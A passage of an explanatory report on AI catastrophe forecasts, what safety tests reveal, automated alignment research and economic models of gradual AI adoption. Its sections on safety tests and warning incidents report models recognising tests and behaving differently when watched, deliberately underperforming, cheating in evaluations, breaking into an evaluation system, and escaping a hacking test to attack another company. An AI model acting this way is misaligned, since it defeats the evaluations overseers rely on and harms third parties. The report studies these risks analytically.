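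*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament from the Forecasting Research Institute, examines the 38 of 172 questions that had known outcomes and finds that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The experts' closer forecast gives little reason to trust them more about extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and forecasters' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their views on long-term risk.

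Newer estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveyed in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also from the institute, reports experts' separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Slow progress means AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress means it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. In September 2026, the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* added the median forecast of four leading AI models. The 2022 figures below are from a post on the tournament's AI forecasts that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. They all concern an AI-related catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

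| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The fall in the experts' median from 12% to 5% is not good evidence that experts have become less worried, because the two panels had different members. There is also little sign that the spread of forecasts has shrunk. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even the four AI models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

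Other surveys used different questions, so their results can't be joined into a trend. In a 2023 survey cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030. Those estimates are far above the figures in the table, but a catastrophe in that study could be a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping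 frontier development, a preference that people with quite different estimates of the danger could share.

One part of the uncertainty should shrink soon. The 2026 experts put the risk by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and by 2030 they will know which description fits better. But they could learn how capable AI has become without learning anything about whether developers can align a very capable system.

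Accidents that humanity survives would be more direct evidence. In 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, so a planner who waits for this kind of warning could wait years.

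### What a passed safety test is worth

Developers and governments don't have to wait for accidents, because they can test AI systems before release. The strength of a test result as evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which for a pass is

(chance that a safe model passes) / (chance that a dangerous model passes).

Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. The ratio of these pass rates is 9.5, and a pass lowers a 20% probability of danger to 2.6%. If the ratio were 1, the result would not change the probability.

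Now suppose a dangerous model has a 70% chance of recognising the test and behaving well during it, in which case it passes as often as a safe model would. A dangerous model then passes 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 10% = 69.5% of the time.

| | Model behaves the same when tested | Dangerous model may recognise the test |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| Chance of danger before the test | 20% | 20% |
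| Chance of danger after a pass | 2.6% | 15.5% |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 82% | 60% |

In the second case, a fail is still strong evidence of danger, but a pass is only weak evidence of safety. If society will release a model only when the chance of danger is below 5%, only the first kind of test can change the decision, because the second leaves that chance at 15.5% after a pass and 60% after a fail. A pass on the second test would be enough for release only if the chance that a dangerous model recognises the test were under about 12%.

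More tests of the same kind don't solve the problem. A dangerous model that detects one test will probably detect the next, and one that detects every test passes as often as a safe model. In this example, no number of passes would bring the chance of danger below 14.9%. With the simpler kind of test, two independent passes would bring it to 0.3%.

The 70% is invented, and nobody knows the right number for a truly dangerous model. But the assumption that models behave the same way in tests as elsewhere has become harder to defend. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines leading models before their release, found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). More generally, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that frontier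 models are becoming harder to oversee.

In December 2025 AISI reported that models could deliberately underperform on tests when someone prompted them to, though at that time it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). This matters for tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that underperformed would seem less dangerous than it is.

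Cheating is another source of error. AISI's researchers built a monitor to detect models that cheat in evaluations, and they treat its count as a lower bound because it can miss cases. In one hacking test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. The attempt did no damage and set off a security alert. It was an informative accident, but an analyst who looked only at the test score would have learned nothing from it.

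Present tests are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that one is safe. This makes them useful to a society that plans to continue unless it sees a warning, but they may be of very little use to one that plans to wait for proof of safety.

### The pace of safety research

Better tests and safer models both depend on research, which until recently could go only as fast as human researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call human researchers the bottleneck in alignment and describe an attempt to relieve it with AI agents. The agents studied how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents recovered 97% of the performance normally lost by not training on correct answers, in 800 cumulative hours of work that cost about $18,000.

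In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the same idea to ten known faults, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and built on each other's results for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions. The researchers also held out one benchmark per fault to check whether the improvements generalized.

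In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on held-out benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the best human idea closed 20%. On the seven faults for which the 28 human researchers submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

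The comparison favoured the agents, because they tried roughly 150 methods per fault and the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure and agents search for fixes. Their check for lost abilities was also fairly loose. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten models, by around 10 points or more on five, but the samples were too small for these drops to disqualify a method.

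All this progress makes models safer by fixing known faults, but it reveals little about the total danger. Fixing a model can also make a test less informative. Take the example above, in which 20% of models are dangerous and a pass lowers the chance of danger to 2.6%. Suppose developers train every model to do well on the test, and this makes half of the dangerous models safe but only teaches the other half to pass. The training has helped, because only 10% of models are now dangerous. But safe and dangerous models now all pass, so a model that passes has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Society would be safer if it released only the untrained models that passed, since 2.6% of those are dangerous.

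Chen and colleagues took precautions against this. They required progress on several benchmarks at once, after finding that training on a single one did not produce general improvement, and they used open-ended audits as a final check. In their experiments on larger models, they also rejected any method that made a model more likely to notice that it was being evaluated. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, though the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

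Many important questions, such as which research is worth doing, have no benchmark and require judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make that judgment, using 92 pairs of safety research proposals for which experienced researchers had a clear preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans and 50% by chance. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so almost all the models were statistically close to guessing.

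Human judgement was not very reliable either. Before discussion, researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the strongly held opinions. The discussions corrected some obvious misreadings, which may be why they helped more here than in the forecasting tournaments. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

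If AI agents produce safety research faster than people can judge it, the amount of research may grow much faster than the information in it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could lead people to believe a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. One reason is that the agents' errors are correlated, because the agents share training data and methods and their studies share assumptions.

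Several studies that find an AI safe are much weaker evidence if their errors are correlated. Suppose each of five studies has a 10% chance of finding a dangerous AI safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong about a dangerous AI is one in 100,000. If they all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all be wrong if it were, the chance is at least one in 20. A hundred more studies that rely on the same assumption would not bring it below that.

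The same difficulty has appeared in practice. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes three automated projects that each produced a couple of hundred batches of dense technical output. People who read the output often misunderstood what had happened, and the scores the agents were improving often failed to measure what the task was meant to achieve.

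Defences against misuse have also improved without becoming secure. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules but several hours for a later generation, about 40 times longer, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

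### From today's models to stronger ones

Even reliable evidence about today's models is useful to the planner only if it applies to the models that might cause a catastrophe. Some researchers doubt that it does. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that a fault may be too minor in a weak model for anyone to build a benchmark for it, and then become dangerous in a stronger one. Other faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take far longer than the 30 minutes of training in their study. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes may leave little margin for error if the methods suddenly stop working.

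The contrary view is that the leap can be made in steps, with each generation of AI helping to align a slightly stronger one and researchers checking the result before continuing. Chen and colleagues tried one such step by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early, partly trained version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to align. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. Researchers can also use automated experiments to look for evidence of danger, which *Can we safely automate alignment research?* lists among their possible results.

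But the step was small. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for AI ability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The AI models in the Forecasting Research Institute's September exercise forecast that the best score would reach 176 by March 2027. Small risks also add up. If each step has a 98% chance of preserving alignment and nobody detects the failures, ten steps in a row have an 82% chance of preserving it.

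Current evidence supports the gradual view for faults that people already know how to measure, over modest increases in ability, but it does not settle the question for faults that nobody has seen. Which view is right affects what a pause could achieve. If today's models resemble stronger ones closely enough, researchers can learn from them during a pause, much as biologists could study a plant while the forest was still standing. Otherwise, researchers can get the evidence only by building stronger models. Safety methods developed on weak models may then fail on strong ones too, so a long pause would bring little information and little safety progress, unless it produced theoretical advances that don't depend on existing systems. A pessimist might still want to stop because the risk of continuing is too high, but that argument comes from Jones's one-shot models and does not depend on learning.

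## Gradual adoption when evidence arrives with time

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (final version 2024) presents a sequential model centered on learning by waiting. Each year, a planner decides how much of the economy should use the new technology.

### Many sectors and a possible disaster

The economy has many sectors, and each uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. A sector's output equals the quality of the technology it uses, Q_O for the old and Q_N for the new. These grow at rates g_O and g_N.

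The planner assigns probability μ to a disaster, in which the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at random with hazard rate λ. From then on, every sector that uses the new technology suffers yearly damage of δ times Q_N, where δ differs between sectors. Sectors that still use the old technology suffer no damage.

After the disaster, an adopting sector would like to switch back, because the damage is at least as large as its output (δ is at least 1). But with probability η it can't. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less. Until a disaster happens, μ falls according to the formula for quiet years.

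### The rule for each sector

The planner is risk-neutral and discounts the future at rate ρ. A sector should use the new technology when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη·[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

(The published rule also allows the new technology to suit some sectors better than others.) The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that the disaster arrives and the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the loss to such a sector, which gives up everything it would have produced with the old technology and suffers damage in excess of its output for ever.

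In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is one half, so the yearly chance of getting stuck is 0.5%. The old technology's future output is worth 50 times its current yearly output. Even a sector with δ equal to 1 should therefore not adopt at the start unless the new technology is at least 25% better.

The rule can also be solved for δ. Writing R for Q_O/Q_N, a sector should adopt if its δ is below the *damage threshold*

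L = 1 + (ρ − g_N)·[(1 − R)/(μλη) − R/(ρ − g_O)].

This threshold rises as the new technology pulls ahead and as the planner becomes less worried about a disaster.

The rule depends on the planner's current belief but not on how that belief may change. Until the disaster comes, a sector can switch freely between the two technologies, so using the new one this year restricts next year's choice only if the disaster happens in between. Clearing the forest, by contrast, removed the later choice immediately. A sector that holds back keeps its freedom to stay with the old technology if the disaster comes.

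### Forty years or sixty

In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman set old-technology growth at 2% and the discount rate at 4%. The new technology grows at 2.6% or 3.8%, based on a forecast of what AI and other automation could add to American growth. Both technologies start at the same quality. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Damage ranges evenly from one to five times a sector's output. The 20% prior probability of disaster is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser harms.

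Adoption is complete after about 40 years at 2.6% growth and almost 60 years at 3.8%. Before then, the threshold formula gives the adoption shares, provided no disaster has happened. This report adds the 3% growth case to the paper's example.

| Year | Chance of disaster (μ) | Adoption at 2.6% growth | At 3% | At 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 11% | 5% |
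| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 40% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 92% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Adoption complete | | year 43 | year 41 | year 59 |

Take the 2.6% case. After 20 years, R is 0.887 and μλη is 0.0021, so

L = 1 + 0.014 × (53.7 − 44.3) = 1.13.

Since δ runs from 1 to 5, about 3% of sectors are below this threshold. After 40 years, R is 0.787 and μλη is 0.00082. The threshold is then

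L = 1 + 0.014 × (260.8 − 39.3) = 4.10,

and 78% of sectors are below it.

Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they risk, and the safest ones adopt first. It is also typically convex, meaning that it speeds up. A sector's expected damage is δ multiplied by the chance of disaster, μ, so the highest acceptable δ depends roughly on 1/μ, which rises from 12 in year 20 to 19 in year 30 and 31 in year 40.

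The convex shape depends on how sectors differ. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), sectors face the same damage but gain different amounts from the new technology. Learning then favours adoption that slows over time, at least when the two technologies grow at similar rates and a disaster is already fairly unlikely.

Acemoglu and Lensman describe gradual adoption as a way to allow more learning. In their model, though, society learns at the same speed regardless of what it adopts, and learning brings adoption forward. If the planner's estimate stayed at 20% forever, no sector would adopt before year 37 in the 2.6% case. Only 1% of sectors would have adopted by year 40, and the share would never exceed 70%.

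### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

Surprisingly, it can be right to adopt a more promising technology more slowly. An example is a sector with δ equal to 3 after 40 years without a disaster. All amounts here are shares or multiples of the new technology's current yearly output.

| | 2.6% growth | 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output from adopting | 21% | 51% |
| Loss if the sector gets stuck | 182 years of output | 1,024 years of output |
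| Expected loss per year of use | 15% | 84% |
| Best choice | Adopt | Wait |

Faster growth more than doubles the gain but makes the possible loss more than five times as large. Damage grows along with the technology, and when growth is close to the discount rate, damage far in the future counts almost as much as damage today. For the same reason, the technology's total value is very large, and a short delay gives up only a small fraction of it. As g_N approaches the discount rate, adoption at any date falls to zero. The threshold formula gives an adoption share in year 40 of 30% at 3.8% growth but less than 2% at 3.99%.

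Faster growth doesn't always slow adoption, even in this example. Adoption starts and finishes earlier at 3% growth than at 2.6%, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner. At 3.8% growth, adoption is also further along than at 2.6% until about year 22.

The result is also sensitive to the discount rate. If the rate is 5% instead of 4%, adoption is complete after about 32 years at 3.8% growth and 36 years at 2.6%, so the technology with faster growth is fully adopted first. The contrast between 40 and 60 years is due in large part to 3.8% being so close to the 4% discount rate.

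Two assumptions about damage also matter. Acemoglu and Lensman find that if damage stays constant as the technology improves, faster growth speeds up adoption, and adoption is much quicker in both cases. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where damage would be smaller than output. They defend assuming that damage grows by arguing that many suspected dangers of AI increase with its abilities. For example, better AI writes more persuasive disinformation. They add that when the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large justifies a longer delay, even if the expected damage is small.

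### The same numbers in a one-shot model

Now suppose the planner must decide at the start, for each sector, whether to adopt immediately or never. Sectors that can switch back after a disaster still do so. With the same numbers, 62% of sectors should adopt immediately if the new technology grows at 2.6%, and all of them should if it grows at 3.8%. If no sector could switch back, the shares would be 23% and 92%.

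The one-shot planner therefore adopts far more at the start than the sequential planner, who adopts nothing. Faster growth makes the one-shot planner more willing to adopt, but it delays full adoption in the sequential model.

The one-shot planner misses the value of waiting in a sector with δ equal to 3. In the 2.6% case, never adopting is worth 50 years of the sector's initial output, and adopting immediately is worth 52.7. Waiting 35 years, then adopting only if there has been no disaster, is worth 63.7. Only part of this advantage comes from learning. The two technologies also start out equally good, so a sector that waits gives up very little in the early years.

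### Firms and the regulatory sandbox

In the model, private firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage they cause. In one illustration, firms bear damage equal to the square root of δ, so a firm in a sector with δ equal to 4 counts only half the damage. By the threshold formula, adoption in the 2.6% case then finishes after about 31 years instead of 43.

Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Social media companies, for example, might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, although the harm to democracy could be severe. Taxing every sector at the same rate would delay adoption but wouldn't correct the order. A *regulatory sandbox* can correct it by letting sectors with low social damage adopt freely and making the rest wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some sandbox is always better than no regulation if firms in every sector bear less than the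 full damage. The regulator needs to know roughly which sectors are the most dangerous.

Actual firms have not waited as long as those in the example, where even unregulated firms wait 18 years at 2.6% growth. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of American businesses were using AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). These figures aren't directly comparable with the example, because a business that uses AI for a few tasks has not switched its whole production process. But many firms evidently see an immediate gain from AI, whereas in the example there is no gain at first. They also don't seem to expect to bear damage larger than their output.

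### How well the model describes extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman mention existential risk, but their main examples are harms that people survive, such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. The model fits these harms much better than it fits extinction, because after such a disaster some sectors still use the old technology, others can return to it, and the planner is still alive to make the change.

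Suppose the disaster kills everyone, including people who never adopted the technology, and still assume that its timing doesn't depend on how many sectors adopt. A sector that holds back then loses as much as one that adopts. Adopting adds nothing to the expected loss, so every sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better. When the disaster is extinction, caution makes sense only if using the technology contributes to the danger.

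One variant of the model replaces the disaster with a discovery. Suppose research may reveal, with the same odds and timing as before, that the technology is lethal. If society is using the technology at that moment, there is a one-in-two chance that it is too late to stop, and everyone dies. Otherwise society uses only the old technology from then on. The planner makes one choice each year for the whole economy.

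The results in this version also depend heavily on risk neutrality. With linear utility, as Jones points out, a year of life is worth only one year of consumption. Extinction then counts as a loss equal to output, no worse than the damage in the mildest sector of Acemoglu and Lensman's example. With Jones's value of life, the loss is six times output, more than in their worst sector. The table shows when the planner should start using the technology if research has found nothing, with the total extinction risk in brackets. The log and gamma rows use Jones's value of life.

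| Utility | 2.6% growth | 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | year 18 (4.0%) | year 9 (6.4%) |
| Log | year 33 (1.9%) | year 20 (3.7%) |
| Gamma = 2 | year 47 (0.9%) | year 29 (2.3%) |

In the slower-growth case, a planner with a gamma of 2 waits about 30 years longer than a risk-neutral one. Faster growth now leads to earlier adoption in every row. If the technology proves lethal, society loses the future it could have had with the old technology, and that loss doesn't grow with the new technology's abilities. The argument that a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly therefore doesn't apply to extinction in this version.

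Risk neutrality also limits the growth rates the model can handle. Unless the discount rate is higher than the new technology's growth rate, the discounted value of future output is infinite and the planner can't compare plans. With Jones's 10% growth, the discount rate would have to be above 10%, which would make $100 in fifty years worth less than $1 today. Log utility avoids this because utility then rises only linearly over time when consumption grows at a constant rate.

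The remaining assumption is that evidence arrives whether or not anyone adopts the technology. In the original 2.6% case, no sector uses it for the first 18 years. It still improves at its full rate, and the planner's estimate of the chance of disaster falls from 20% to 9% because nothing has gone wrong. But if only use can cause the disaster, the estimate should not fall unless researchers were studying the technology closely enough that they would probably have found any danger.

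Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for disinformation, which researchers can study on a small scale, but less so for dangers that appear only in very capable systems or after long use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, classify Acemoglu and Lensman's model as one in which society learns only by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls its assumption "lab learning" and thinks it is why the model recommends delay. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that future work consider early adoption in a few sectors as an experiment, which might increase the risk but might also teach society how to use the technology safely.

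## Learning that comes only from building and using AI

Gans doubts that researchers can discover many of AI's harms in the lab, before people use it widely. For example, generative AI may make it harder for schools to assess students, which could demotivate students, but it also offers new ways to learn. Researchers who measure how a chatbot affects one student in an experiment still can't easily find out how students and teachers will adapt once everybody has one. If researchers can learn about such harms only after people use AI widely, a pause delays that evidence as well as AI's benefits.

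Gans published the final version of this argument in *Economic Policy* in 2025. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the journal's summary for general readers, bases the case for a pause on what society can learn during it. If society can't learn during a pause, only people who are very worried about AI have a reason to want one.

### Gans's two-period model

In each of two periods, a planner chooses x, the share of the economy that uses AI. Each unit of use brings a benefit b. With probability m, AI is harmful and each unit also does damage d. Since d is greater than b, the planner would stop using an AI known to be harmful.

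If AI is harmful, the planner discovers this after the first period with probability x. Using AI everywhere reveals the truth for certain, using it in 30% of the economy gives a 30% chance of finding a real harm, and not using it teaches the planner nothing. If no harm appears, the probability that AI is harmful falls from m to

m(1 − x) / [m(1 − x) + 1 − m].

Under lab learning, the chance of finding a real harm is a fixed number that doesn't depend on x.

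An optimist, in this model, is a planner who would adopt AI even with no prospect of learning, because m is below b/d. A pessimist is one who would not. Gans asks how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period:

| | AI can be withdrawn later | AI cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower or no change for optimists, no change for pessimists |

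"Faster" here means the planner has a stronger incentive to adopt. An optimist who can withdraw AI would use it everywhere from the start anyway, so the extra incentive changes only what pessimists do.

### What optimists and pessimists should do

Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and the planner counts second-period welfare at 90% of its value (a discount factor φ of 0.9). Without learning, the planner adopts AI everywhere if m is below 25% and nowhere if m is above 25%.

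If the planner can withdraw AI, adopting it everywhere is worth

b − md + φ(1 − m)b.

The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The last is the benefit of continuing in the second period if AI turns out to be harmless. The total is positive when

m < (1 + φ)b / (d + φb) = 1.9/4.9, or about 39%.

A pessimistic planner who puts the chance of harm at 35% should therefore use AI everywhere to find out whether it is harmful. The planner loses 0.40 on average in the first period but gains 0.585 in the second.

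If the planner can't withdraw AI, its use in the second period must be at least as high as in the first, even if it proves harmful. More use then brings better information, but leaves society with more of a harmful technology that it can't remove. The best compromise is

x = ½ + (b − md) / [2φm(d − b)].

At an m of 20%, this gives 0.69, so an optimist should keep AI out of about a third of the economy. Below about 15%, the formula gives more than 1, and the planner adopts AI everywhere. Above 25%, the planner must also compare partial adoption with never adopting AI, which is worth zero. Partial adoption is better only until m reaches about 28.6%. With these numbers, irreversible learning by doing speeds up adoption only for planners whose m is between 25% and 28.6%.

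The lab has an 80% chance of finding a real harm. The shares of the economy that should use AI in the first period are as follows.

| Chance of harm (m) | No learning | By doing, AI can be withdrawn | By doing, AI can't be withdrawn | In the lab, AI can't be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0 |
| 27% | 0 | 100% | 45% | 0 |
| 35% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
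| 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Good laboratory research would be better still. At an m of 20%, with irreversible adoption, a planner who waits a period for lab results has an expected value of 0.61, compared with 0.43 for one who learns by doing. The lab would need only a 47% chance of finding a real harm to do as well as learning by doing. The argument for early adoption therefore depends on laboratories being quite bad at finding harms. Gans recommends improving the laboratories, since lab learning may be the cheapest kind.

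He also recommends preparing to limit the damage, with better cybersecurity or tools against misinformation. Such preparation makes a warning less valuable, because there is less harm to avoid, but it also reduces the harm done in the first period. If it cuts d from 4 to 3, a planner who can withdraw AI should adopt AI at any m below 49%, up from 39%. He also suggests funding several AI designs, so that regulators have something to switch to if the dominant one proves harmful.

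### How much a small trial can reveal

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a newspaper commentary, called for more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. In Gans's formal model, a pessimistic planner has little reason to run one. If the planner initially puts the chance of harm (m) at 35%, a trial that covers less than 38% of the economy can't bring that estimate below 25%, the threshold for adopting AI, even if nothing goes wrong. The planner wouldn't adopt AI after such a trial and so has no reason to run it.

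This follows from the assumption that a trial's chance of finding a harm equals its share of the economy. Close monitoring could make a small trial much more informative. Suppose a trial in 5% of the economy has an 80% chance of revealing a real harm. At an m of 35%, this trial is worth 0.38 if the planner can withdraw AI, twice the value of adopting AI everywhere. It is worth 0.34 even if the planner can't undo the trial. The trial would also be worthwhile at an m of 50%, when full adoption would not be.

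Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) make a similar recommendation in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must test it in a sandbox, and then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. They found that taxing harmful algorithms isn't enough, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one believes. Developers also have too little incentive to run such tests, since much of the benefit goes to others. Countries face the same problem, because each can learn from another's experience without taking the risk.

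Some harms are hard to find in any small trial. A trial with a few thousand users, for example, won't show how AI affects a national labour market. Gans's commentary cites social media as a warning, because by the time people worried about its effects on children's mental health, the platforms were already widespread and regulators had no simple remedy.

### Harms that leave nobody to learn

The benefit of learning by doing comes entirely from the cases where AI proves harmful and society stops using it. When m is 35% and AI can be withdrawn, adopting it everywhere is worth 0.185. If the planner could not respond to what happened, it would be worth −0.76.

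If people could learn that AI causes extinction only when it happens, nobody would be left to stop using it. The prospect of learning then gives the planner no extra reason to use AI, whether or not AI could have been withdrawn. Gans wrote mainly about job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which people would survive. His argument extends to extinction only if a dangerous AI is likely to cause a smaller accident first.

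An example shows how likely that has to be. As in the earlier two-stage example, the status quo is worth 100, safe AI 130 and extinction zero. The chance that AI is dangerous is now 40%. Let w be the chance that a dangerous AI gives a warning and society stops in time, at no further cost. Starting to use AI is worth

0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × w × 100 = 78 + 40w,

which is better than the status quo only if w is above 55%. For society to stop in time, an incident must happen early enough, people must understand it, and they must act. If the chances of these are 90%, 80% and 70%, w is only about 50%, and society should not start.

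### Warning incidents

People who study AI risk often call a survivable accident that reveals a larger danger a *warning shot*. A possible example came in July 2026, when the AI platform Hugging Face reported an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* identified them as the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, both of which had escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that they were trying to steal the answers to the test. They carried out tens of thousands of automated actions.

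This incident doesn't fit neatly into either of Gans's categories. It happened during a laboratory test, so nobody needed to adopt the models to learn from it. But OpenAI had to build them first, and the test harmed another company. In Gans's model, the only downside of laboratory research is the time it takes. But laboratory research can also cause accidents if the AI systems can break out of their tests.

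What others learn from an accident depends on what the developer tells them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help in investigating the breach at his company, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported growing calls for the company to publish more. Governments are poorly prepared to collect such information. Fewer than 30% of the countries assessed in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

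Even a well-documented near miss can mislead people. If a near miss is five times as likely with a dangerous technology as with a safe one, it should raise a 10% estimate of danger to 36%. But managers may see it as proof that their safeguards work and lower their estimate instead. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are prone to this kind of complacency. The paper compares developers with the organisations behind the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and warns that an organisation can follow all its safety procedures and still cause a catastrophe. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* points out that investigators tend to find many earlier warnings after a major accident, partly because people had reasons to ignore them when nothing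 terrible followed at once.

The cause of a failure is also harder to find with AI. Engineers can take apart a failed valve, but nobody can yet analyze in detail what went wrong inside an AI's mind, according to *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Developers may therefore learn that a model is dangerous without learning how to make the next one safe.

The last requirement is action. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay, lists conditions that an incident must meet to produce an effective response. It must come early enough, make a strong, sudden impression, surprise people, lead them to blame AI, and make them want to restrain it. A pandemic that somebody created with AI's help might fail the last two conditions, because investigators might never establish AI's role and governments might respond by using more AI to prevent the next outbreak.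 The essay also notes that COVID-19 killed at least 15 million people, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

Competition can also weaken the response to a warning. In Tan's model of two countries racing to build AGI, a warning that raises both countries' estimates of the damage hardly changes their incentive to deploy first, because the loser gets almost nothing. If each country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the warning can even speed up the race. Tan concludes that a warning helps only if it is severe enough to change the rewards, for instance by leading governments to hold developers liable.

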